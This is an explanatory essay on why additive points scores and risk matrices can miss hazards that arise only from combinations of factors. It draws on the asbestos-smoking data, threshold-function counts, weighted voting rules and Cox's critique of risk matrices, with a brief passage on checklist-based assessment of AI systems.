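# Why risk scores that add up points can miss dangers that come from combinations of factors

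## What a points score is and what counts as a combination danger

A points score is a tool for rating risk. Its user rates several factors separately, turns each rating into a number, adds the numbers and compares the total with a cut-off at which someone has to act. A factor can be any capability, condition or trait that is relevant to the harm, such as a patient's breathing rate or a borrower's debts. Some scores first multiply each rating by a weight, so that some factors count for more. Hospitals use points scores to decide which patients need a doctor at once, and lenders use them to decide who gets a mortgage. Groups that assess AI tools have begun to rate them in much the same way.

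Adding up points works well for some dangers. Three loose floor tiles, for example, are roughly three times as bad as one. But a combination danger is absent or small unless certain factors are present together, and a tool that assesses one factor at a time may be unable to detect it.

### A toy score

A building manager might use a points score to find rooms where someone could be seriously hurt. The manager rates each room from 0 to 3 on four factors: leaking propane, open flames, household bleach and acid descaler. The factors have equal weight, and any room with a total of 6 or more gets a visit.

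| Room | Propane | Flames | Bleach | Descaler | Total | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler room | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | Explosion |
| Laundry | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | Chlorine gas |
| Garage | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | Minor |
| Kitchen | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | Minor |

Propane explodes when it meets a flame, and bleach and acid give off chlorine gas when they mix. Each pair is a pathway, meaning a set of factors that together are enough to cause harm. The garage and the kitchen contain as many worrying things as the other two rooms, but neither contains a complete pathway.

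The totals are still identical. The garage's 0 for flames should almost rule out an explosion, but its 3 for bleach makes up the missing points. Adding lets a high rating on one factor offset a low rating on another, whether or not the factors are related. A low rating can also offset high ones and hide a danger. If the only flame in the boiler room is a pilot light, and the manager rates it 2, the room's total falls to 5. The manager then visits the garage and skips the boiler room, which could explode.

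People put up with this for good reasons. A points score is quick, and a tired person can work it out by hand. Anyone who disputes a total can see which rating produced it and argue about that rating. The manager also needs to know very little, only four weights and a cut-off. A lookup table that rates every combination of levels directly would need 256 entries for the same four factors, and nobody would have any experience of most of those combinations.

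### Interaction depends on the scale

Statisticians say that two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. This definition doesn't specify how to measure an effect, and whether two factors interact can depend on the measure chosen.

VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, set out the two usual measures. Take the risk of some harm in four groups of people: those with neither factor, with A only, with B only and with both. On the additive scale, an effect is a difference between risks, and the interaction is

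risk(both) − risk(A only) − risk(B only) + risk(neither).

A result of zero means that the extra risk from the two factors together equals the sum of the extra risks from each. On the multiplicative scale, an effect is a ratio of risks. Divide each group's risk by the risk with neither factor, and the interaction is

ratio(both) ÷ [ratio(A only) × ratio(B only)].

Here the neutral result is 1.

Lung cancer among asbestos workers is the classic illustration. Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman (1979), in *Asbestos Exposure, Cigarette Smoking and Death Rates*, followed members of an insulation workers' union from 1967 to 1976. They concentrated on men who had started working with asbestos more than twenty years earlier, and compared them with some 73,000 men from an American Cancer Society study who had worked around dust, fumes or chemicals. A teaching page from Virginia Commonwealth University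 (VCU) reproduces the death rates, which allow for differences in age:

| Group | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 man-years | Extra deaths | Ratio to first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Asbestos only | 58 | 47 | 5.2 |
| Smoking only | 123 | 111 | 10.9 |
| Both | 602 | 590 | 53.2 |

Suppose you knew only the first three rows and had to guess the fourth. Adding the extra deaths to the base rate gives 11 + 47 + 111, or about 170. The true figure is more than three times as high. Multiplying the ratios gives about 56 times the base rate, or about 630 deaths, which is within about 5 percent of the true figure. So the interaction is very large on the additive scale and almost absent on the multiplicative one.

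*Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, a review, splits the 53-fold risk on the additive scale into 1 part for the base risk, 10 for smoking, 4 for asbestos and 38 that arise only when the two are combined. But it notes that nobody can divide up the biology of an individual tumour in this way.

The 1979 result is so neat partly by luck. Death certificates showed four deaths from lung cancer among the 891 insulators who had never smoked regularly, so one death more or fewer would have changed the figure in the "asbestos only" row by about a quarter. Later evidence is messier. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk* (Ngamwong, Tangamornsuksan, Lohitnavy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 17 studies and found odds ratios (which for a rare disease are close to ratios of risk) of 1.70 for asbestos alone, 5.65 for smoking alone and 8.70 for both. Adding the separate effects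 would predict about 6.4 for both, and multiplying them about 9.6. The observed figure lies between these predictions, closer to the second. Results from single groups of workers vary more. *Absence of multiplicative interactions between occupational lung carcinogens and tobacco smoking* (El Zoghbi, Salameh, Stücker and colleagues, 2017) lists a British cohort with interaction on the additive scale only, and a cohort of Quebec miners with no detectable interaction on either the additive or the multiplicative scale.

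Taken literally, the Quebec result would be odd. VanderWeele and Knol explain that if two factors both have an effect, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. In their invented example, the risk is 2 percent with neither factor, 5 percent with one, 7 percent with the other and 10 percent with both. The extra risks add up exactly (3 + 5 = 8), but the ratios do not multiply, because 2.5 × 3.5 is 8.75 and the risk with both factors is only 5 times the base. If the 7 percent is changed to 4 percent, the ratios multiply exactly (2.5 × 2 = 5), but the sum of the extra risks falls short by 3 percentage points. A study that finds no interaction on either scale probably has too few cases to detect it.

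Saying "these factors interact" therefore conveys very little unless the speaker names both a scale and a harm. Asbestos causes both lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, but the two differ in how asbestos and smoking combine to affect risk. According to *Asbestos and disease*, the added risk of mesothelioma from asbestos is about the same for smokers and non-smokers, whether measured as a difference or as a ratio.

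### Which scale to care about

The additive scale is usually better for making decisions because it measures how many people are affected. At the 1979 rates, ending asbestos exposure for 100,000 smokers would prevent roughly 480 lung cancer deaths a year once their risk had fallen to that of unexposed smokers, compared with 47 for 100,000 non-smokers. The ratios barely show this difference, because asbestos multiplies the risk about fivefold in both groups.

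VanderWeele and Knol give the example of women with a mutation called factor V Leiden, who have about seven times the usual risk of a dangerous blood clot. Oral contraceptives raise the risk of clots by about the same ratio in women with and without the mutation, so there is almost no interaction on the multiplicative scale. But because women with the mutation start from a much higher risk, the pill causes many more additional clots among them than among the same number of women without it. A doctor who looked only at the ratios might wrongly conclude that the mutation does not matter when prescribing the pill.

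Epidemiologists largely accept the argument. Thompson and Zhao (2020), in *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity*, quote the STROBE statement, a widely used set of reporting guidelines, on a consensus that the additive scale is more appropriate for public health and clinical decisions. However, in 2009 Knol and colleagues looked at 75 studies from leading epidemiology journals and found that most examined interaction in some form, but only one reported it on the additive scale. This is probably because logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, produces the multiplicative measure automatically, while the additive one takes extra work.

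Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a points score can reproduce a multiplicative pattern by awarding points for ratios. If one point stands for a doubling of risk, asbestos gets 2.4 points, because it multiplies the death rate by 5.2, and smoking gets 3.4. A man with both gets 5.8 points, which translates to a 56-fold risk, close to the observed 53-fold risk (5.7 points). A score that adds deaths instead of logarithms misses most of the harm.

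Interaction is also a weaker idea than a pathway, because it is a pattern in rates, while a pathway is a claim about which factors together are enough to cause the harm. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman built a theory of causes on such sets of factors in 1976. In his terms, the key question is whether some people would fall ill with both factors present but not with either one alone. Additive interaction can sometimes show that such people exist. Laboratory evidence also suggests that asbestos and smoking share a pathway. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* describes how carcinogens from smoke can stick to asbestos fibres and enter cells with them. It cites a finding that smokers' airways held about fifty times as many fibres of chrysotile, the most common kind of asbestos, as those of non-smokers. Each factor can cause cancer without the other, so this is a less pure example of a combination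 danger than propane and flame.

### Three complaints about adding

When a points score misses a danger, critics tend to say it "ignores interactions". This phrase can mean at least three things, and each needs a different fix.

One complaint is that the weights are wrong. If the building manager cares only about explosions, the manager can set the weights for bleach and descaler to zero. The boiler room keeps its 6 points, the garage and the kitchen drop to 3, and the laundry drops to 0. A cut-off of 5 now picks out the boiler room, even with nothing worse than a pilot light in it. Explosions are a combination danger, and adding up points identifies this one. Anyone with decent records of past accidents can correct the weights this way and still use the same method of adding.

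A points score can also rank groups correctly but get the scale wrong. If points stood for extra deaths, the score would put smoking insulators at about 170 deaths per 100,000, when the true rate is 602. They would still rank highest, but they would fall below a cut-off for action of 300. The error comes from reading the total as an amount of harm and comparing it with a limit set in real deaths. Awarding points for ratios or lowering the cut-off would fix it.

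The most serious complaint is that no weights could be right. A real manager would worry about both explosions and chlorine gas, so the score has to flag the boiler room and the laundry but not the garage or the kitchen. No choice of weights and cut-off can do that, as the next section proves, and giving the points a new meaning does not help. The manager needs something besides the sum, such as an override rule that requires a visit to any room with both propane and a flame, whatever its total.

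Arguments about risk scores often go wrong because the two sides have different complaints in mind. A defender who offers to adjust the weights has answered only the complaint that the weights are wrong. A critic who points to a huge interaction on the additive scale has not shown that a points score must miss it, since asbestos and smoking interact this way and a sum of logarithms handles them well. Finding no interaction on the multiplicative scale also doesn't show that it is safe to add up the deaths expected from each factor alone.

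Even when no set of weights could be right, the harm may be small. The manager could set the cut-off low enough to visit all four rooms, with only two wasted trips. In a building with no garages or kitchens of this kind, the plain sum would work. But if each visit is expensive, or there are thousands of rooms, the manager can't afford a low cut-off and some boiler rooms will go unvisited. For any tool in use, it therefore matters whether its factors combine in a way that no set of weights can capture and, if so, how much harm the cut-off misses.

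## Which combinations a sum can and cannot represent

The building manager could use a plain sum to identify the danger of an explosion by giving no points for bleach and descaler. The same method can exactly represent any danger that comes from a single combination of factors. If a harm requires three yes-or-no factors at once, those three each get a weight of 1, every other factor gets a weight of 0, and the cut-off is 3.

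A sum can also represent some overlapping pathways. A fire might need propane plus either an open flame or a faulty switch that sparks. A score can represent this exactly with 2 points for propane, 1 each for the flame and the switch, and a cut-off of 3. Propane with either ignition source reaches 3, but a flame and a faulty switch without propane reach only 2.

If no factor ever makes things safer, a weighted sum can represent every possible pattern of danger for three or fewer yes/no factors. Three factors allow 20 such patterns, including the one where every combination is dangerous and the one where none is. Four factors allow 168, and no weights work for 18 of them.

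### The smallest failure

Call the four factors A, B, C and D. A with B is dangerous, and so is C with D. But A with C is safe, and so is B with D. Write a, b, c and d for the weights and t for the cut-off. A score that gets all four cases right must satisfy

a + b ≥ t  
c + d ≥ t  
a + c < t  
b + d < t

Adding the first two lines gives a + b + c + d ≥ 2t, while adding the last two gives a + b + c + d < 2t. These can't both be true, so no such score exists. The proof holds for any weights, including fractions and negative numbers.

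This argument also covers graded ratings, such as the manager's scale from 0 to 3. Between them, the boiler room and the laundry have one 3 and one 0 for each factor, and so do the garage and the kitchen. No matter how the manager converts ratings into points, the two dangerous rooms together get the same total as the two harmless ones. So if both dangerous rooms reach the cut-off, at least one harmless room must too.

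The manager can make only that one mistake by counting flames and descaler double. The boiler room and the laundry then get 9 points each, the garage 6 and the kitchen 12, so a cut-off of 9 leads to one wasted trip, to the kitchen.

The manager's score combined two unrelated harms, explosions and chlorine gas, but a score for a single harm can fail in the same way. Suppose a fire needs a fuel, which can be propane or petrol, and a source of ignition, which can be a flame or a faulty switch. Propane with a flame is dangerous, and so is petrol with a faulty switch. Exchanging the flame and the petrol between these pairs leaves two fuels together and two sources of ignition together, and neither pair can start a fire. The same proof therefore applies. A sum can correctly score one fuel with two sources of ignition, but adding a second fuel makes that impossible.

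All 18 failures with four factors contain a swap of this kind, in which two dangerous pairs exchange members and both become safe. For a harm with exactly two longer pathways, the answer depends on how many factors each pathway has that the other lacks. If each has at least two, exchanging one of them for one of the other's leaves both pathways incomplete, so no sum can represent the harm. If either has only one, suitable weights exist.

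### Multiplying instead of adding

Some tools multiply ratings instead, but a product can also fail to distinguish one combination from another. If the manager rates each factor from 1 to 4 to avoid zeros, the boiler room scores 4 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 16, the same as the other three rooms.

No choice of positive ratings can fix this. As with the asbestos death rates, logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, and a larger product always has a larger logarithm. Multiplying the ratings and acting at 16 therefore gives the same decisions as adding their logarithms and acting at the logarithm of 16. Since this is a points score, the four-factor proof applies to it too. Going back to ratings that start at 0 doesn't help either, because each room lacks two of the factors, which makes all four products 0.

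Multiplying the factors within each pathway and then adding the results does work. With the original ratings, propane × flames + bleach × descaler gives 9 for both the boiler room and the laundry, and 0 for both the garage and the kitchen. But the manager has to know which factors to multiply, which the plain score didn't require.

### A way to spot the problem

In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey worked out when adding points for two factors can reproduce a ranking. Suppose one factor has levels a, b and c, and the other has levels x, y and z. If a with y is at least as bad as b with x, and b with z is at least as bad as c with y, then a with z must be at least as bad as c with x. Any additive score meets this condition because b and y cancel when you add the two comparisons, as the weights did above.

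Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) gives a condition that is easier to use when there are three or more factors. For any group of factors, the ranking of their combined levels must stay the same whatever levels the other factors are fixed at.

The building fails this test. When propane is at 3 and bleach is at 0, a room with a flame but no descaler is more dangerous than one with descaler but no flame. When propane is at 0 and bleach is at 3, the room with descaler is more dangerous. A manager who checks one factor at a time would never notice the failure, because increasing any of the four never makes a room safer. It appears only when someone compares two factors at different levels of the other two.

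Failing the test suggests, but does not prove, that a sum with a cut-off will misclassify some cases, because a cut-off doesn't require a full ranking. Even the two-factor case of propane and flame fails the test, because a flame makes a room more dangerous only if the room contains propane. A sum with a cut-off can still sort those rooms correctly. To show that no cut-off could work, a critic has to find a swap.

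### Meehl's two questions

In the examples so far, no factor ever made things safer. If factors can also make things safer, a sum can fail to represent the risk from just two of them. The psychologist Paul Meehl's *Configural Scoring* (1950) describes the most extreme case, using a test with two true-or-false questions. Half of the patients with some illness answer "true" to both, and the other half answer "false" to both. Half of the healthy people answer "true" and then "false", and the other half answer "false" and then "true".

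Half the patients and half the healthy people answer "true" to each question, so neither question is useful alone. The two answers together identify every patient, because patients answer both questions the same way and healthy people don't. But adding up the "true" answers gives patients 0 or 2 and healthy people 1, and no single cut-off separates 1 from both 0 and 2. Changing the weights doesn't help, because the two kinds of patient still have the same average score as the two kinds of healthy person, so no cut-off can separate the groups.

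Some dangers depend only on whether two factors match. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road will collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right, so you can't judge the risk by knowing which side only one of them keeps to. Most hazards are different, because a second hazard seldom cancels the first.

Many clinicians hoped that looking for patterns in patients' scores on real tests would improve their predictions. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, describes a search for such patterns in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire scored on a set of scales. The search used data from 1,263 psychiatric patients whose clinics had diagnosed them as psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg found that a simple formula, which added three scales and subtracted two, predicted the diagnosis better than any of the usual pattern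 rules. He also checked whether 65 such rules captured anything that a sum had missed. Only one showed a statistically significant link, no more than chance would produce.

Ganzach eventually improved Goldberg's formula slightly by adding rules that measured how widely a patient's scores varied within the psychotic scales and within the neurotic ones. With these rules, one high score counted for more than several middling scores with the same average. The formula's correlation with the diagnosis rose from 0.44 to 0.46 in one set of patients and from 0.41 to 0.45 in another. Ganzach attributed this to clinics at the time diagnosing psychosis from one marked psychotic symptom, so that a manic patient, for example, did not also need to be paranoid.

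So the sum accounted for nearly all of the predictive accuracy, even though experts in the field had been sure that patterns mattered. Ganzach credits Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan with the general explanation. If each factor pushes the outcome in the same direction whatever the other factors are, a sum will usually capture most of the variation, even when the true rule is not a sum. This is a good argument for points scores when the aim is to be right about most people. It is much weaker for rare dangers, because a correlation is calculated across all patients, and a pathway that occurs in one case in a thousand barely affects it.

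### How many patterns a sum can represent

Mathematicians call a pattern of yes/no factors a threshold function if some set of weights and a cut-off can produce it. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists how many of these functions there are, under *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*. The table compares these counts with the number of all possible patterns, then makes the same comparison for patterns in which no factor ever lowers the risk.

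| Factors | All patterns | Sum can represent | No factor makes things safer | Sum can represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 168 | 150 |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | 94,572 | 7,581 | 3,287 |
| 6 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 15,028,134 | 7,828,354 | 244,158 |

The two patterns in the first row that a sum cannot represent are Meehl's pattern and its opposite, in which mismatched answers indicate illness. The last two columns matter more for risk tools. With four factors, a sum can represent 89 percent of the patterns counted there, but this falls to 43 percent with five factors and 3 percent with six.

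The 97 percent figure for six factors is a share of the possible patterns, not the chance that a six-factor tool will fail. The table counts every pattern once, and most patterns on six factors involve many overlapping pathways that no real hazard is likely to have. Hazards with one pathway, or with one factor common to every pathway, are probably far more common in practice than in the table. Still, as factors are added, the number of patterns grows much faster than the number that sums can represent, so a tool's designers can't assume that suitable weights will exist if they include enough factors.

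### Right in principle, wrong in use

A sum can also fail badly when suitable weights exist but nobody has found them. For example, three of ten yes/no factors might be dangerous together and the other seven harmless. Of the 1,024 possible profiles (lists of which factors are present), 128 contain the dangerous combination. An assessor who doesn't know which factors matter gives all ten factors one point each.

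| Cut-off | Profiles flagged | Dangerous profiles caught (of 128) | Share of flagged profiles that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 968 | 128 | 13% |
| 5 | 638 | 120 | 19% |
| 6 | 386 | 99 | 26% |
| 7 | 176 | 64 | 36% |
| 8 | 56 | 29 | 52% |

A cut-off of 3 catches every dangerous profile but flags nearly all the harmless ones too. The score then barely helps the assessor, since 13 percent of flagged profiles are dangerous, compared with 12.5 percent of all profiles. A cut-off of 8 makes the workload manageable but misses 99 of the 128 dangerous profiles, including the simplest one, which has the dangerous triple and no other factors. That profile gets 3 points, while a profile with only the seven harmless factors gets 7.

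Real profiles are not equally common, so the figures for an actual tool would depend on how often each profile occurs. An assessor who learns which three factors matter can easily make the score perfect by giving the other seven a weight of zero, but there are 120 possible triples to choose from among ten factors. If the other seven factors contain a second dangerous triple, the rule for two pathways applies, and no set of weights can make the score perfect.

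### One score per pathway

The general fix is to score each pathway separately and act on the highest score. The manager would add the points for propane and flames to get an explosion score, and the points for bleach and descaler to get a toxic gas score.

| Room | Explosion score | Gas score | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler room | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Laundry | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Garage | 3 | 3 | 3 |
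| Kitchen | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A cut-off of 5 now flags both dangerous rooms and neither harmless one, even if the boiler room has only a pilot light. Each score is still a plain sum and keeps a sum's advantages. The manager must keep the two scores separate, because adding them brings back the old total of 6 for every room.

With yes/no factors, giving each pathway its own score always works, as long as no factor reduces the danger. Each score reaches its cut-off only when all the factors in its pathway are present, and a profile is dangerous if any score reaches its cut-off.

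Scoring requirements sometimes takes fewer scores than scoring pathways. The fire with two fuels and two sources of ignition has four pathways but only two requirements, fuel and ignition. The manager can score each requirement separately and act on the lower score, which takes two scores instead of four. A third fuel would only add a term to the fuel score.

### What voting rules add

Researchers who study voting have worked on the same problem for decades. In a weighted vote, each member has a number of votes, and a motion passes if its supporters' votes reach a quota. A points score with a cut-off works the same way, with factors in place of members and danger in place of passing.

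Some voting rules that look complicated can be written as weighted votes. A motion in the UN Security Council needs nine of the fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. *Determining the dimension of the EU Council voting rule* (Ley and Merkert, 2026) gives weights that reproduce this rule if nobody abstains. Permanent members get 10 votes each, the others get 1, and the quota is 54. All five permanent members plus four others have exactly 54 votes, but if one permanent member is missing, the other fourteen members have only 50. A risk tool can treat a factor that every pathway needs in the same way, by giving it so many points that the other factors can't reach the threshold without it.

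The US Congress is different. If we ignore the president and tied votes, a bill needs 218 of the 435 representatives and 51 of the 100 senators. Suppose two groups of supporters each just meet both requirements. If one group gives the other a representative in exchange for a senator, one ends up short of representatives and the other short of senators. The trade turns two winning groups into two losing groups with the same members overall, so no single weighted vote can represent the rule, which requires a bill to pass two separate tests.

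*Dimension of the Lisbon voting rules in the EU Council* (Kurz and Napel, 2015) describes a theorem by Alan Taylor and William Zwicker that generalizes this argument. If no weights can represent a voting rule, then some trade of members among winning groups turns all of them into losing ones, though it may involve more than two groups. A list of cases can therefore always prove that no weights work when that is true.

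Kurz and Napel studied the Council of the European Union, which had 28 members at the time. A motion passes in the Council if at least 55 percent of the countries support it and those countries contain at least 65 percent of the EU's population. It also passes if no more than three countries fail to support it, whatever their populations. This last clause hardly matters in practice. Of the roughly 268 million possible groups of supporters, 30,340,708 meet the two percentage requirements, and the clause adds only ten more.

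Those ten exceptions can greatly increase the number of weighted tests needed. Without the clause, two tests would be enough. Kurz and Napel showed that the clause raises this to at least 7 if a motion must pass every test, and the shortest list they could find had 13,368. *An upper bound on the dimension of the voting system* (Chen, Cheung and Ng, 2019) lowered the upper figure to about two dozen. Ley and Merkert then found a list of eight for the 2014 populations, and another group had already shown that no shorter list would work. If a motion has to pass only one of the tests, the list needs at least 2,000. Three tests are enough if the rule can combine "and" with "or", as the treaty does.

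The treaty's wording is a better model for a risk tool than Ley and Merkert's eight tests. The tests are exact, but three of them give Germany no weight, and nobody could guess their purpose by reading them. An override rule attached to an ordinary score is often clearer than a set of sums that needs no exceptions. Exactness can also add little. Without its last clause, the Council's rule would be wrong about ten of the 268 million possible groups of supporters. In a risk tool, ten such errors might be trivial or might matter more than any others, depending on how bad and how likely those cases are.

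### The cost of knowing the pathways

Acting on only the highest score ignores the other pathways. The garage has half of each pathway, so a visitor could make it dangerous by bringing either a lighter or some descaler. A room with propane alone gets the same highest score of 3, although only the lighter would make it dangerous. When the missing factors come and go, a room with several half-complete pathways is riskier than a room with one, and the plain total reflects that better.

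The larger drawback of a tool that scores pathways is that someone has to know the pathways in advance. Ten factors can form 1,013 different sets of two or more, and a person has to tell the tool which of them are dangerous. Designers can learn the common ones from past accidents. For a danger that has never caused an accident, they have to rely on theory or on tests that try factors together.

A repaired score that omits a pathway can do worse than the plain sum. Suppose the manager doesn't know that bleach and descaler give off chlorine when mixed, and keeps only the explosion score. The laundry now gets 0, lower than even the garage, and looks like the safest room in the building. The plain sum gave it 6, the same as the boiler room. The manager could use both scores and visit any room where either is high. To include the laundry, the cut-off for the sum would have to be 6 or lower, and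 the manager would again be visiting the garage and the kitchen.

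## Risk matrices: rating hazards by likelihood and severity

A risk matrix is a grid that helps people decide which hazards to deal with first. The user rates each hazard for likelihood and severity, then finds the cell where the two ratings meet. The cell's colour gives the priority, usually green for low, yellow for medium and red for high. Project managers, military engineers and public health agencies use grids like this.

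A common version has five levels on each side. The building manager might define them so that each level is ten times the one below:

| Rating | Likelihood (times a year) | Severity (loss each time) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001–0.01 | $100–$1,000 |
| 2 | 0.01–0.1 | $1,000–$10,000 |
| 3 | 0.1–1 | $10,000–$100,000 |
| 4 | 1–10 | $100,000–$1 million |
| 5 | 10–100 | $1 million–$10 million |

Many users combine the two ratings into one number. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, adds them, which gives a total from 2 to 10. Adding and multiplying can rank hazards differently, although Talbot writes that they would set the same priorities. For example, a rare disaster with a likelihood of 1 and a severity of 5 ranks above a modest hazard with ratings of 2 and 3 if the ratings are added (6 to 5), but below it if they are multiplied (5 to 6). Adding is the better choice on the manager's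 scales, where each extra level of likelihood or severity makes the expected loss (likelihood times severity) about ten times as large. The total therefore works like a logarithm of the expected loss. If the levels were equal steps, such as 20, 40 and 60 percent, multiplying would match the expected loss more closely.

Either method can still put two hazards in the wrong order. Suppose one hazard causes a $90,000 loss about 0.9 times a year, and another causes a $110,000 loss about 0.11 times a year. Both get a likelihood rating of 3, but the first gets a severity rating of 3 and the second gets a 4, so the second ranks higher whether the manager adds or multiplies. But the expected loss is $81,000 a year from the first hazard and only $12,100 from the second.

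### Which cells can be red

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, worked out how a designer would have to colour a matrix to make its colours agree with expected losses. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains the three conditions he set:

- **Weak consistency:** every hazard in a red cell has a higher expected loss than every hazard in a green cell.
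- **Betweenness:** a small rise in likelihood and severity never takes a hazard straight from green to red.
- **Consistent colouring:** hazards with equal expected losses get the same colour, as far as a grid allows. Cox applies this only to red and green.

These conditions sound undemanding, but they settle most of the colours. If likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, in four equal bands, only one arrangement of three colours meets all of them:

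| Likelihood | Severity 0–0.25 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.5–0.75 | 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75–1 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 0.5–0.75 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 0.25–0.5 | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0–0.25 | Green | Green | Green | Green |

No cell in the bottom row can be red, because each includes hazards that almost never happen. A hazard with a severity of 0.9 and a likelihood of 0.01 has an expected loss of 0.009, less than that of many hazards in the bottom-left cell. The same argument applies to the left column. Red and green cells also can't share an edge. If the second cell in the 0.5–0.75 row were green and the next one red, a hazard with an expected loss of 0.49 × 0.74, or 0.36, would be green, while one with an expected loss of 0.51 × 0.51, or 0.26, would be red.

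Even this colouring guarantees very little. Green hazards have expected losses of up to 0.25 and red ones start at 0.25, but yellow overlaps both, running from 0.06 to 0.5. A 24 percent chance of the worst possible outcome is rated green, unless the designer makes the lowest likelihood band much narrower. Many designers don't meet even this standard. A review in JPT, an oil-industry journal, found that most of the papers it examined had coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

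### Range compression

A matrix gives all hazards in a cell the same colour, however much they differ. Cox calls this range compression. He calculates that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, rated twelve infections that blood transfusions can pass on. They multiplied each infection's frequency in Canada by a severity score. The results in the low-risk cells ranged from about 0.003 for bacterial contamination to 3 for TT virus, a thousandfold difference.

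Range compression can also reverse a ranking. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated with a matrix from an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both get the highest frequency rating, even though the first happens 840 times as often. Because an ounce counts as negligible, the first leak is rated a medium risk, while the second is rated high. But the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

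### When the worst hazards are the rarest

Risk matrices perform worst when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern to be normal, because organizations have worked to make the most serious accidents less frequent.

Cox imagined a set of hazards whose likelihood always equals a fixed number minus their severity, and a matrix with only two levels on each side. If the fixed number is 0.75 and both scales are split at 0.5, a hazard with a severity of 0.4 and a likelihood of 0.35 is low on both scales and rates as a low risk. A hazard with a severity of 0.65 and a likelihood of 0.1 is high on one scale and rates as medium. Yet the expected loss, which is likelihood times severity, is 0.14 for the low risk and 0.065 for the medium one.

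The same thing happens with every such pair, because all the low risks have expected losses above 0.125 and all the medium ones have 0.125 or less. A manager who used the colours to decide which hazard in a pair was worse would always be wrong, whereas flipping a coin would give the right answer half the time.

Real hazards rarely follow such a neat line. Among the transfusion infections, frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), but the medium risks still had higher expected harm than the low ones. Vatanpour and colleagues found this order reversed only after adding four invented hazards, based on a curve they had fitted to the data. Their example supports Cox's warning that a matrix can mislead, but not the idea that matrices usually do worse than chance.

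### Where combinations get lost

The designer of a risk matrix can choose the colour of each cell separately. The matrix is then a lookup table that can represent any interaction between its two axes, and a five-by-five grid has only 25 cells to fill in. If the axes were propane and flames, the designer could use red only where both were high. Meehl's pattern, which no sum can represent, would need red in two opposite corners. A designer who calculates the colours from a sum or a product (which is a sum of logarithms) can't represent every interaction.

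Information about combinations is lost before a hazard is placed in the matrix, when the user combines many factors into one rating. Suppose the manager rates the likelihood of a serious accident by starting at 1 and adding a level for each dangerous item in the room. The boiler room, laundry, garage and kitchen each contain two such items, so they all get a 3. If an accident would be equally severe in each, all four rooms go in the same cell and get the same colour, however the matrix is coloured.

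Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, suggest this kind of counting for organizations that use AI. They list 64 factors that an assessor can observe, and as a rule of thumb each relevant factor raises a rating by one level. For example, if an AI system might leak sensitive data, its impact rating would rise from 1 to 4 if it had many users, very sensitive data and very valuable data. Murphy and Matthews argue that questions about observable facts leave less room for wishful thinking than a single guess about the overall risk. They let assessors adjust a rating when factors interact, and call for more research on combinations that are worse than the sum of their parts. Until someone identifies those combinations, assessors have to make these adjustments using the judgment that the list was meant to replace.

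People also miss combinations when they rate related hazards one at a time. A hospital might rate "power cut" as harmless because the backup generator will start, and "generator fault" as harmless because the mains supply is on. Both would be rated green, but patients could die if they happened at once. Adding an entry for the combination would solve this, but nobody can work out its likelihood from the two individual ratings. If each problem occurs on one day in 100 and they are unrelated, they coincide on one day in 10,000. If the same floods cause both, they could coincide on one day in 100, which is two levels higher on a scale like the manager's.

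Many organizations rank possible repairs and fund them in order until the money runs out. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, shows that this can waste money when the benefits of the repairs are uncertain and correlated.

Overlapping repairs are a simpler version of the problem. Suppose the manager can afford two of these three repairs:

| Repair | Expected loss prevented if done alone |
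|---|---|
| Fix the boiler room's propane leak | $10,000 a year |
| Remove the boiler room's flame | $10,000 a year |
| Ventilate the laundry | $6,000 a year |

Working down the list, the manager does both boiler room repairs and saves only $10,000 a year, because either one alone would prevent the explosion. Fixing the leak and ventilating the laundry would save $16,000. Ranking measures one at a time can also undervalue them. If propane and petrol stand beside the same flame, removing only one fuel achieves little, so neither removal ranks high, even though doing both would prevent a fire.

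Uncertainty is another reason to consider repairs together. Two gas alarms with the same type of sensor may both fail, so one alarm and a fan could be safer than two alarms. Cox recommends choosing the whole set of repairs at once, as an investor chooses a portfolio.

### From a product to a table

Krisper lists 24 problems with matrices and similar scores, from choosing the factors to making the final decision. Several concern arithmetic. Ratings such as "low" and "high" only put things in order, so multiplying their numbers has no clear meaning. If the five levels were numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead of 1 to 5, they would keep their order, but the rare disaster described earlier would score higher than the modest hazard (16 to 8) instead of lower (5 to 6).

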